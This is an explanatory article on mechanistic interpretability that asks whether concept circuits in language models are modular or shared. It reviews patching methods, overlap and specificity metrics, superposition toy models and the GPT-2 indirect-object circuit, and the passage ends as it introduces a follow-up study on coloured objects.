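# Are concept-specific circuits in neural networks modular or shared across concepts?

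## What is a circuit for a concept, and when is it modular?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions are good. Engineers don't choose what each weight does, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a trained network do what. They have not settled whether a network handles each concept or task in its own separable part, as a modular design would, or in parts that many concepts share.

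Whether circuits are modular or shared matters most to people who want to remove specific knowledge from a model. Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help anyone culture a dangerous pathogen. If the relevant knowledge sits in its own part of the model, the developer can switch that part off and keep the rest of the model's knowledge of biology. But if the model also uses that part to answer questions about vaccines, switching it off damages those answers too.

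Researchers mostly study this question through circuits, which are small subgraphs of a network's parts that are causally responsible for a given behaviour. Whether two circuits share any parts depends a good deal on what counts as a part.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long vector of numbers for each token of the text and sends it up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as a running sum:

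rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here r₀ is the token's initial vector, aᵢ is what layer i's attention adds, and mᵢ is what its MLP block adds. Since all of these are summed, each part can affect any later part, even one many layers up. The architecture doesn't separate concepts, so any separation must come from training.

Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", for example, heads carry information about the Colosseum to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel. Each handles only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the whole stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

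A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block consists of neurons and processes each token's stream separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the resulting number, to the stream. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A circuit's granularity is the size of the units used to describe it. Those units can be individual neurons or larger components, which are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The five models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each have 2.6 to 4 billion weights, 234 to 1,188 components, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

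Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units for describing a circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of attention heads. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activations (the numbers inside it on a given input) that stands for one concept.

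To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list, f = g(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and g is a nonlinear function. Training pushes almost all entries of f to zero. The decoder then reconstructs x by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry, and those directions are the candidate features. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it perform about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The features also depend on the text used to train the SAE, so they may not be the network's own basic units.

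### Concepts, facts, skills and dispositions

To find a circuit for a concept, researchers choose prompts that require the model to use the concept and identify the parts of the model that produce the answer. Strictly speaking, the circuit they find is for those prompts, not for the concept itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". They caution that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

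Used loosely, "concept" can also refer to facts, skills and dispositions. A concept is something the network can represent, such as Texas. A fact is a link between concepts, such as Austin being the capital of Texas. In the example, replacing Texas with California changed the concept, but the network could still look up capitals. A skill is a procedure that also works on inputs that weren't in the training data, such as adding two numbers. A disposition is a tendency to respond in one way when the network could respond in another, such as refusing harmful requests.

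Removal means something different for a fact, a skill and a disposition. Deleting the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas should leave the model able to talk about Texas and name other capitals. Deleting addition removes an unlimited number of answers, along with whatever else relies on adding. A model that loses its disposition to refuse loses no knowledge. So evidence that one fact can be removed without damaging anything else is weak evidence that a skill can be, and even weaker evidence that a disposition can.

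### How researchers find a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with an example about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every component shows which ones deal with the landmark. Components that behave identically for both prompts, such as those that register that the sentence is in English, do not show up.

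Patching parts one at a time is slow, so researchers approximate it in large studies. They multiply the difference between a part's activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the answer with respect to that part, which scores all the parts at once. One common method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Another, relevance patching (RelP), uses a modified gradient that needs only one backward pass. The top-scoring parts, perhaps the top 10%, are then called the circuit.

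### Four tests of a circuit

The oldest requirement is sufficiency: the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour. The test relies on ablation, which means switching a part off by setting its output to zero or to an average. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures what remains. Arora and colleagues score the result as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

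where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and "nothing" is a model with every part ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Necessity runs the other way. The researcher ablates the circuit itself and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Removing any large piece of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set of parts of the same number and type:

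necessity = (accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two heads, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Restoring either head in a broken run brings the answer back, so each looks sufficient, but breaking only one in a normal run changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a similar arrangement for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "After Anna and Tom came in, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Its primary heads copy the name to the output, and backup heads take over when a researcher ablates the primary ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, patched each group by itself and measured an effect of 0.74 for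 the backups and 0.14 for the primary heads. When they held other heads at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the primary heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a pattern of results from interventions: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Published circuits often fail strict tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits: whether the circuit matches the full model, whether removing it removes all information about the task, and whether it is free of superfluous connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed all three. Of the four discovered in trained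 transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years passed none. They were still far from random subnetworks.

Li and Subramani add two more requirements. One is consistency, which means that the same parts recur across examples of a task. They extract a circuit for each prompt, define the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least some fraction of the prompts, such as half, and measure how much of each prompt's own circuit this common set covers. If it covers little, the circuit for a task such as addition describes hardly any individual addition prompt well.

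A circuit is specific if it belongs to its task more than to others. An MLP block that every task depends on will appear in the circuit for addition on every prompt, and ablating it will break addition, but we learn nothing about addition in particular by finding it there. In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits made of components tended to be consistent but unspecific, while circuits made of neurons tended to be specific but inconsistent.

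How modular a concept is at a given granularity depends mostly on the degree to which ablating its circuit removes the behaviour that relies on the concept (necessity) and little else (specificity).

### Overlap and specificity in numbers

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

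It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no part in common. Specificity needs ablation data. Write D(A, B) for the accuracy that task A loses when a researcher ablates the circuit of task B. Li and Subramani's specificity gap is then

gap(A) = D(A, A) − the average of D(A, B) over all other tasks B

A gap near zero means that task A suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing someone else's.

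Suppose the circuits for two tasks have ten attention heads each and share seven. Together they contain 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 different heads, so their Jaccard index is 7/13, or about 0.54. This overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of ten from GPT-2 small's 144 heads would share fewer than one head on average. But the overlap alone does not show that the tasks use the same mechanism. The following invented ablation results, in percentage points of accuracy lost, are consistent with it.

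| | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A's circuit | 80 | 10 |
| Ablate B's circuit | 15 | 75 |

The gap is 80 − 15 = 65 points for task A and 75 − 10 = 65 for task B, so both tasks are highly specific. Each task depends mainly on the three heads exclusive to its circuit, and the seven shared heads contribute little to either. A method that keeps the ten best-scoring heads will keep all ten even if only three of them matter. A second set of invented numbers fits the same overlap equally well.

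| | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A's circuit | 80 | 75 |
| Ablate B's circuit | 80 | 75 |

Now both gaps are zero. Only the seven shared heads contribute, and the exclusive ones have no effect. The figure of 0.54 does not distinguish this case from the previous one.

The specificity gap also ignores the damage that ablating a task's circuit does to other tasks. Suppose ablating A's circuit lowers performance on both tasks by 80 points, while ablating B's circuit lowers performance on B by 80 points and on A by only 10. A then has a large gap of 70 points, even though removing A this way would mean losing B too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a "net" score, which is the damage that ablating a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage it does to the others. Here, A's net score is zero. Net is more relevant for someone who wants to remove a capability,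 because it includes the damage to other tasks.

Overlap figures can also be misleading when a small circuit lies wholly inside a large one. If the small circuit has five heads and the large one has fifty, the Jaccard index is only 0.1, even though the large circuit contains every head in the small one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore also divide the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 in this example.

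Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single copying task, changing only how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The discovery method was apparently finding different but interchangeable subgraphs. Overlap also depends on which method is used. Li and Subramani's two methods produced component circuits for the same task with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between different tasks under EAP-IG alone.

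### Three things that go by the name of sharing

When two circuits do have parts in common, there are at least three possible reasons, and they have different consequences for removal.

Two concepts may appear to share a component only because the unit of analysis is too large. For example, both can depend on the MLP block in layer 12 but use entirely different neurons within it. Ablating the whole block damages both concepts, but ablating only the neurons that one concept uses would remove it without damaging the other. Csordás and colleagues make a similar point that two computations can pass through the same neurons while each uses its own weights.

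Sharing by need is different because the tasks use the same step, so dividing the components more finely won't separate them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model can work out a year of publication by adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the prediction depends on it. To stop the model dating citations without impairing its addition, a developer would have to target what is specific to citations, such as the features for when a journal began. If a dangerous capability consists mostly of ordinary skills in an unusual combination, there may be little specific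 to it that a developer could target.

However, networks do not always share a circuit between tasks that need the same operation. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, on separate inputs. In one type, a recurrent network, removing the weights used for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% but left accuracy on the second at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, with a very clean module for the first sum.

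Finally, two concepts may share a neuron because the network has too few neurons to give each concept its own. For example, one neuron might respond to both the names of pathogens and Portuguese verbs, which are unrelated. Ablating it to remove knowledge of pathogens would also harm the model's Portuguese, which nobody could predict from the meaning of the concept being removed. By contrast, ablating a step that several tasks need harms only tasks that use that step. But neither concept depends on sharing the neuron. If the two correspond to different directions in the activations, a developer can suppress one direction and leave the other mostly intact, with some interference if the directions are not quite at right angles.

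Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a single table of ablation results, since all three produce overlap and damage to other concepts. Repeating the measurement in different units can help. Overlap from oversized units should shrink when the researcher moves from components to neurons or weights. Overlap from lack of room should shrink when the researcher moves from neurons to features, if the features are good. Sharing by need should persist at every granularity.

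## Why would a network share machinery between concepts?

A network might use the same parts for two concepts because both require the same intermediate step, or because it has more concepts to handle than parts. A step that both concepts need should stay shared however large the network is. But if a neuron handles both addition and the names of rivers only because the network has too few neurons, a larger network could use separate neurons for them, and a retrained one might pair addition with something else.

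### Skills that build on simpler skills

One reason to share steps between tasks is the number of possible tasks. If there are h basic operations and each task chains T of them, there are hᵀ possible tasks, so a hundred operations and three steps give a million. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues that learning each of these from scratch is infeasible, and that a general system has to learn the basic skills and how to combine them. Sharing steps would be more efficient, but training doesn't always find the efficient solution. For example, the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice.

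Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the question with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In their main experiment, each input has 64 task bits, which are random, and four control bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of four task bits, and the sets don't overlap. In an "atomic" task, one control bit is on and the right answer is the parity of its four task bits. In the "composite" task, all four control bits are on and the right answer is the parity of their 16 task bits. The network has to learn from examples which bits determine the answer.

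The composite task is very hard to learn directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, and even knowing 15 of the right bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the last one can still flip it. A network therefore gets almost no signal that it is getting closer. The atomic tasks are much easier because there are only about 635,000 ways to choose four bits. Once a network can do those, the composite task is easy too, because the parity of all 16 bits is the parity of the four atomic answers. For example, if the four sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the atomic answers are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their parity is 0, the same as the parity of the 16 bits, which contain ten ones.

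When the training data included the atomic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, usually within 200 million samples. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the random draws of data. When the data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion samples.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer of these networks computes the small parities and the second combines them. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the composite task less often (19 of 40), and those that did took much longer. Widening the single layer until the network had as many weights as the deeper one didn't help (16 of 40). But the atomic tasks helped even the networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the small parities in, so this kind of reuse can't be the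 whole explanation. The result also shows only that simple tasks help a network learn a complex one, not how much of the finished circuits the tasks share. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that many narrow skills can be learned from narrow data.

When a complex skill relies on simpler ones, the dependence is one-way. If a network computes a large parity by combining small ones, breaking a small parity should break the large one, but breaking only the combining step should leave the small ones intact. Removing only the complex skill therefore requires finding that step, which may be a small part of the whole circuit.

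### Entanglement without an obvious common step

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks on two families of tasks that used different bits. Each family had three atomic tasks on three bits apiece and a composite task on all nine. If networks were modular by default, each family would have its own neurons.

The researchers tried to keep A's composite task while removing B's. They ablated neurons one at a time, scored each by how much the error on A's composite task changed, and then deleted neurons starting with the lowest scores. They then trained the remaining network on A's composite task for 1,000 steps. That is too short to learn the task from scratch, so if performance recovered, some of the original mechanism must have survived.

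The families were often entangled. The researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on A's composite task. In many networks, they could then recover some accuracy on B's as well, but in others the deletions robustly removed the network's ability to do B's task. The outcome varied with the random seed and the width of the network. Some individual neurons mattered to most of the tasks in both families.

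A need for the same computation is a poor explanation for this sharing, because the two families read different bits. Both do need the parity of three intermediate answers, which the same neurons could in principle compute. But that need should be about the same for every seed, so it would not easily explain differences between seeds. A simpler explanation, from Michaud and colleagues, is that ordinary training provides no incentive to keep circuits in separate neurons, so they can end up sharing some.

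They then added such a push, a penalty called the group lasso:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains the weights θᵢ into and out of one neuron, along with its bias. The penalty is lower when the weights are concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose the squares of the weights add up to 4. If all the weights belong to one neuron, the penalty is √4 = 2. If four neurons share the total equally, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the plain sum of squares, which is 4 in both cases, so it does nothing to concentrate the weights.

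After 10,000 steps of training on A's composite task with this penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming that task, but they could not recover B's task at any level of pruning. So A's task did not need the neurons it had shared with B's. However, the extra training destroyed B's task, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can hold both families in separate neurons.

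They pruned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in Python code, and found signs of the same diffuseness. At first, choosing which parts to delete by their estimated importance for Python worked better than choosing at random, but further training removed the difference. Both versions lost half their neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, and both returned to the original model's error on Python after about 5,400 steps. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, deleting parts at random should have done more lasting harm. This is weaker evidence than the parity experiment, because further training could have rebuilt the lost skill and the researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could do.

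### More features than dimensions

Lack of room would force a network to share even if training did reward separation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which they could watch this happen. Its input x is a list of n feature values, which represent the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The small network has to squeeze them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

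h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

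Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second sum is interference, which occurs when the directions of features i and j overlap, so that the reading for feature j includes part of feature i. In this linear version, representing more than m features never gives a net benefit.

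The ReLU changes that. When feature i alone is active with value 1, the reading for feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ), where the correct value is zero. If the overlap Wⱼ · Wᵢ is negative, the ReLU removes the error. If it is slightly positive, a negative bias can cancel it. Errors then come mainly from features that are active together, which is why sparsity matters so much.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). If the network stores one feature perfectly and always guesses "off" for the other, its expected squared error is p. If it instead stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, it reads both correctly unless both are on. In that case they cancel and it misses both, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing gives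 a lower error whenever p is below one half. For example, if each feature is on 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In related experiments with one more feature than dimensions, the network switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension.

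### How many directions fit

Fitting five features into two dimensions is a modest gain, but high-dimensional spaces have far more room. In m dimensions, at most m directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with m if they can overlap slightly.

To see why, choose vectors of length 1 at random. The dot product of two of them is a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√m. The chance that it is larger than some tolerance ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than N²e^(−mε²/2). If this is no greater than 1, then at least one choice of N vectors must have no such pair at all. That gives room for at least

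N = e^(mε²/4)

directions. With a tolerance of 0.1, which means angles within six degrees of a right angle, 4,096 dimensions have room for at least 28,000 directions and 8,192 dimensions for at least 780 million. Doubling the dimension squares the number.

These figures concern storage, but a circuit also has to compute. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of simple logical combinations (A and B, C and D, and so on). The number of combinations such a network can compute grows slightly slower than the square of its width. Doubling the width squares the number of features a layer can store, but no more than about quadruples the number of combinations it can compute. Lack of room may therefore constrain the neurons that do the processing much more than it constrains the residual stream.

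Even when neurons are scarce, training doesn't always lead to sharing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes far more, it handled all 100 somewhat inaccurately, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve features. The number of neurons was the same in both cases, so scarcity alone did not determine whether the network shared them.

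### What removing one feature does to the others

The pentagon, five features of equal length spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, is small enough that we can calculate the effect of an ablation exactly. Projecting out one feature's direction deletes the part of the activation that points along it. Any other feature at angle θ to the removed one loses a fraction cos²θ of its squared length, and the remainder lies on the one line perpendicular to the removed direction.

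| Angle from the removed feature | Overlap (cos θ) | Squared length lost | Position on the remaining line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72° | 0.309 | 9.5% | 0.951 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 65.5% | 0.588 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 65.5% | −0.588 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 9.5% | −0.951 |

The two neighbours lose about 9.5% of their squared length, and the two features on the far side lose about 65%. The negative overlaps do the most damage, although they were harmless in normal operation because the ReLU removed them. An ablation can therefore expose sharing that previously caused no visible harm.

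Ablating this direction does more than shorten the other features. The features at 72° and 144° now point in exactly the same direction and differ only in length, so a weak signal from one looks like a strong signal from the other. Someone who ablated the direction to remove one concept would damage the other four, even though the concepts are unrelated in meaning. Rearranging the features wouldn't reduce their total squared overlap. Summed over each feature's overlap with every other one, it is 7.5 for the pentagon, which Shi and colleagues show is the minimum for five directions of equal length in a plane.

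An intervention does better if it subtracts the unwanted feature only in proportion to the output of that feature's reader. Suppose the reader has a bias of −0.309. When one neighbour is active alone at full strength, the reading is 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and it is also zero for the features on the far side, so the intervention leaves those inputs unchanged. It still makes mistakes when both neighbours are active, because their overlaps add up to 0.618 and the reading is no longer zero. Ablating a feature through a sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, so it can do less damage than projecting out a direction if the autoencoder has found the right features.

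Projection also disturbs other features much less in high dimensions. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average, so removing one of 4,096 dimensions reduces another feature's squared length by about 0.02%. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for this pattern in four families of language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the matrix that produces the final output. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They did not measure the layers in between, where most of the computation happens.

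Some removals can still do substantial damage even when the average damage is small. Projecting out r of m directions at random removes about r/m of each remaining feature. If 400 of 4,096 directions are removed, each feature loses about 10%, which is what a neighbour loses in the pentagon. Removing a single fact might take only a few directions, whereas removing a broad field of knowledge could take hundreds. Some features also overlap more than others. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features got nearly perpendicular directions, while the rarer ones had shorter vectors and overlapped more. If that holds in language models, removing specialised knowledge may damage other rare knowledge more than common knowledge.

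### What pushes concepts apart

Interference gets worse as more features are active at once. If k features are active at full strength and their directions in an m-dimensional space are random, the noise in a simple linear reading is about √(k/m). With 4,096 dimensions, 40 active features produce noise of about 0.1 on a signal of 1, while 400 produce about 0.3. The ReLU can filter out small noise but not large noise. Shi and colleagues report that the width has to grow nearly as the square of k to guarantee an accurate linear reading for every combination of k active features.

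*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a model in which each feature receives a share of a dimension, between 0 and 1, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, every feature's share is two fifths. In the paper's model, many features receive either a full dimension or none, depending on how much they reduce the loss. So the concepts that a network uses most are the most likely to have their own direction.

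Features that occur together would also interfere often if their directions overlapped, so separating them reduces interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set were always active together. The network learned almost perpendicular directions for the features within each set, and the overlaps were between the sets. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. On this account, knowledge about pathogens would overlap least with other biology that appears in the same texts, and most with subjects that never appear with it.

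Sparsity makes sharing less harmful when neurons are scarce, as the toy model shows, but it favours separation when neurons are plentiful and activity is the limiting resource. Suppose only active neurons use resources. If two features almost never occur together, a shared neuron is active about as often as two dedicated neurons combined, so sharing saves nothing and still causes interference. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts on each token, would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

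*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for networks whose activity can't be negative and uses energy. A neuron that encodes a variable needs a bias large enough to keep its activity above zero when the variable is at its lowest. If two variables can be at their lowest at once, a neuron that mixes them needs the sum of the two biases. With biases of 1 each, the mixed neuron uses (1 + 1)² = 4 units of energy, while separate neurons use 1² + 1² = 2 in total. If the two lows never coincide, the mixed neuron needs a smaller bias and may use less energy than separate ones. Modularity therefore depends on which combinations of values occur, and this predicted it better than measures of statistical independence did. Two sparse features are usually both at zero, their lowest value, which favours separate neurons.

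### Telling the two reasons apart

Adding neurons to a network should reduce sharing caused by a scarcity of neurons, but not sharing that exists because concepts need the same computation. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) comes close to testing this in small networks that start with eight neurons. The method splits each neuron into several sparser ones, so that the network has more neurons but no more connections. With 100 input variables, the total share of dimensions available to features rose from 6.2 to 14.2 when the split followed the logical structure of the task, and to 15.0 when it was random. With 60 variables, the average similarity between neurons fell from 0.28 to about 0.14 with either kind of split. Since a random split worked about as well as an informed one, the benefit seems to have come from the extra neurons, which suggests that the tasks had been sharing neurons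 because of scarcity rather than a common step they needed.

Another way to test why concepts share machinery is to retrain the network from a different seed. If two tasks need the same step, they should share it in most networks that learn to reuse it, whereas concepts that share for lack of room should often share with different concepts when the seed changes. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared the effective connections between features. The connections that helped the network agreed across seeds, while those that came only from interference were unrelated. In networks trained for longer, the interference became more structured but still differed between seeds, while the helpful connections agreed perfectly. Correlations in the data can still group the same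 features in every network, so agreement across seeds doesn't prove that the features need the same step. But disagreement is fairly good evidence that they don't, and the entanglement that Michaud and colleagues found did vary with the seed.

The pattern of damage also helps show why concepts share machinery. If one skill is a component of another, damaging the first should impair the second, but not the reverse. Overlap between directions is symmetrical, since projecting out feature A removes the same fraction of feature B's squared length as projecting out B removes from A's. The effects on behaviour can still differ, because later layers may rely more on one feature than on the other. Damage to related concepts might also seem to indicate a common step, and damage to unrelated ones a lack of room in the network.

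That last inference is unsafe. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy network on real text, using the 10,000 most frequent words as features (leaving out words such as "the" and "of"). When they compressed the words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together, and in a network with 1,000 dimensions the months of the year formed a circle. This happens because interference between correlated features can be useful. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so mixing in a little of the signal for "December" improves the network's estimate of whether "Christmas" is present. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay, because this arrangement needs smaller weights than one that keeps every word distinct.

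This is nearly the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues found for correlated features. In their data, features that occurred together still took independent values, so the strength of one did little to predict the strength of the other. In real text, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, and a network can use them. Ablating "Christmas" in the network of Prieto and colleagues would probably damage "December", even though neither is computed from the other. A developer who saw only that damage could easily mistake it for evidence that the two concepts share a computational step.

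Neither explanation accounts for all the mixing. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several concepts even when the concepts' directions are perpendicular, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. For example, two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to a pair of neurons will each activate both neurons. A network with enough neurons to give each feature its own can also mix features, because its random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several of them. Researchers disagree about how much the neurons of large models mix unrelated concepts. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

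## How much do the circuits of different tasks overlap?

The most direct way to measure overlap is to extract circuits for several tasks and count the components they share. The results vary widely. For one pair of tasks, the circuits shared 78% of their attention heads in one model, but in a larger model of the same family, the two tasks had none of their ten most important heads in common. Studies up to 2024 mostly compared tasks that seemed likely to share steps and reported substantial overlap. Later studies compared more varied tasks in larger models and generally found less.

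### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Much of this work builds on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "After Anna and Tom came in, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. This variant of activation patching replaces an attention head's output only along chosen paths to later parts of the model, which separates the head's direct effect on those parts from its effects through other heads.

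The circuit relies on the fact that one of the names appears twice. It has three main steps:

1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Tom", which means that they copy information mostly from there. Induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. Earlier heads record at the word "came" that the word before it was "Tom", and the induction heads use that record to find the place. Both groups write the position of the first "Tom" into the residual stream.
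2. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this signal to the last word, "to", where it makes later heads attend less to "Tom". The signal contains both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.
3. Name-mover heads at the last word attend to the names in the sentence and copy the ones they attend to. With "Tom" suppressed, they mostly copy "Anna".

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. It includes the heads in these steps, the backup heads, and a few heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. With all other heads ablated, the circuit retains 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

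If the model detects the repeated name, repeating the other name should make errors more common. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Anna" again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "Tom" had no such effect. But the circuit is incomplete. Removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model differently, and a search for such sets found gaps of up to 87% of the original preference.

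Researchers first described induction heads as heads that continue repeated text. If "A B" has appeared and "A" comes up again, they make "B" more likely. In the IOI circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position. An induction head that appears in two circuits may therefore have a different function in each.

### Reusing the circuit for coloured objects

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a model also uses the IOI circuit for a task with different wording and grammar. Each prompt in this task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small is poor at this, so they used GPT-2 Medium after confirming that it has a similar IOI circuit.

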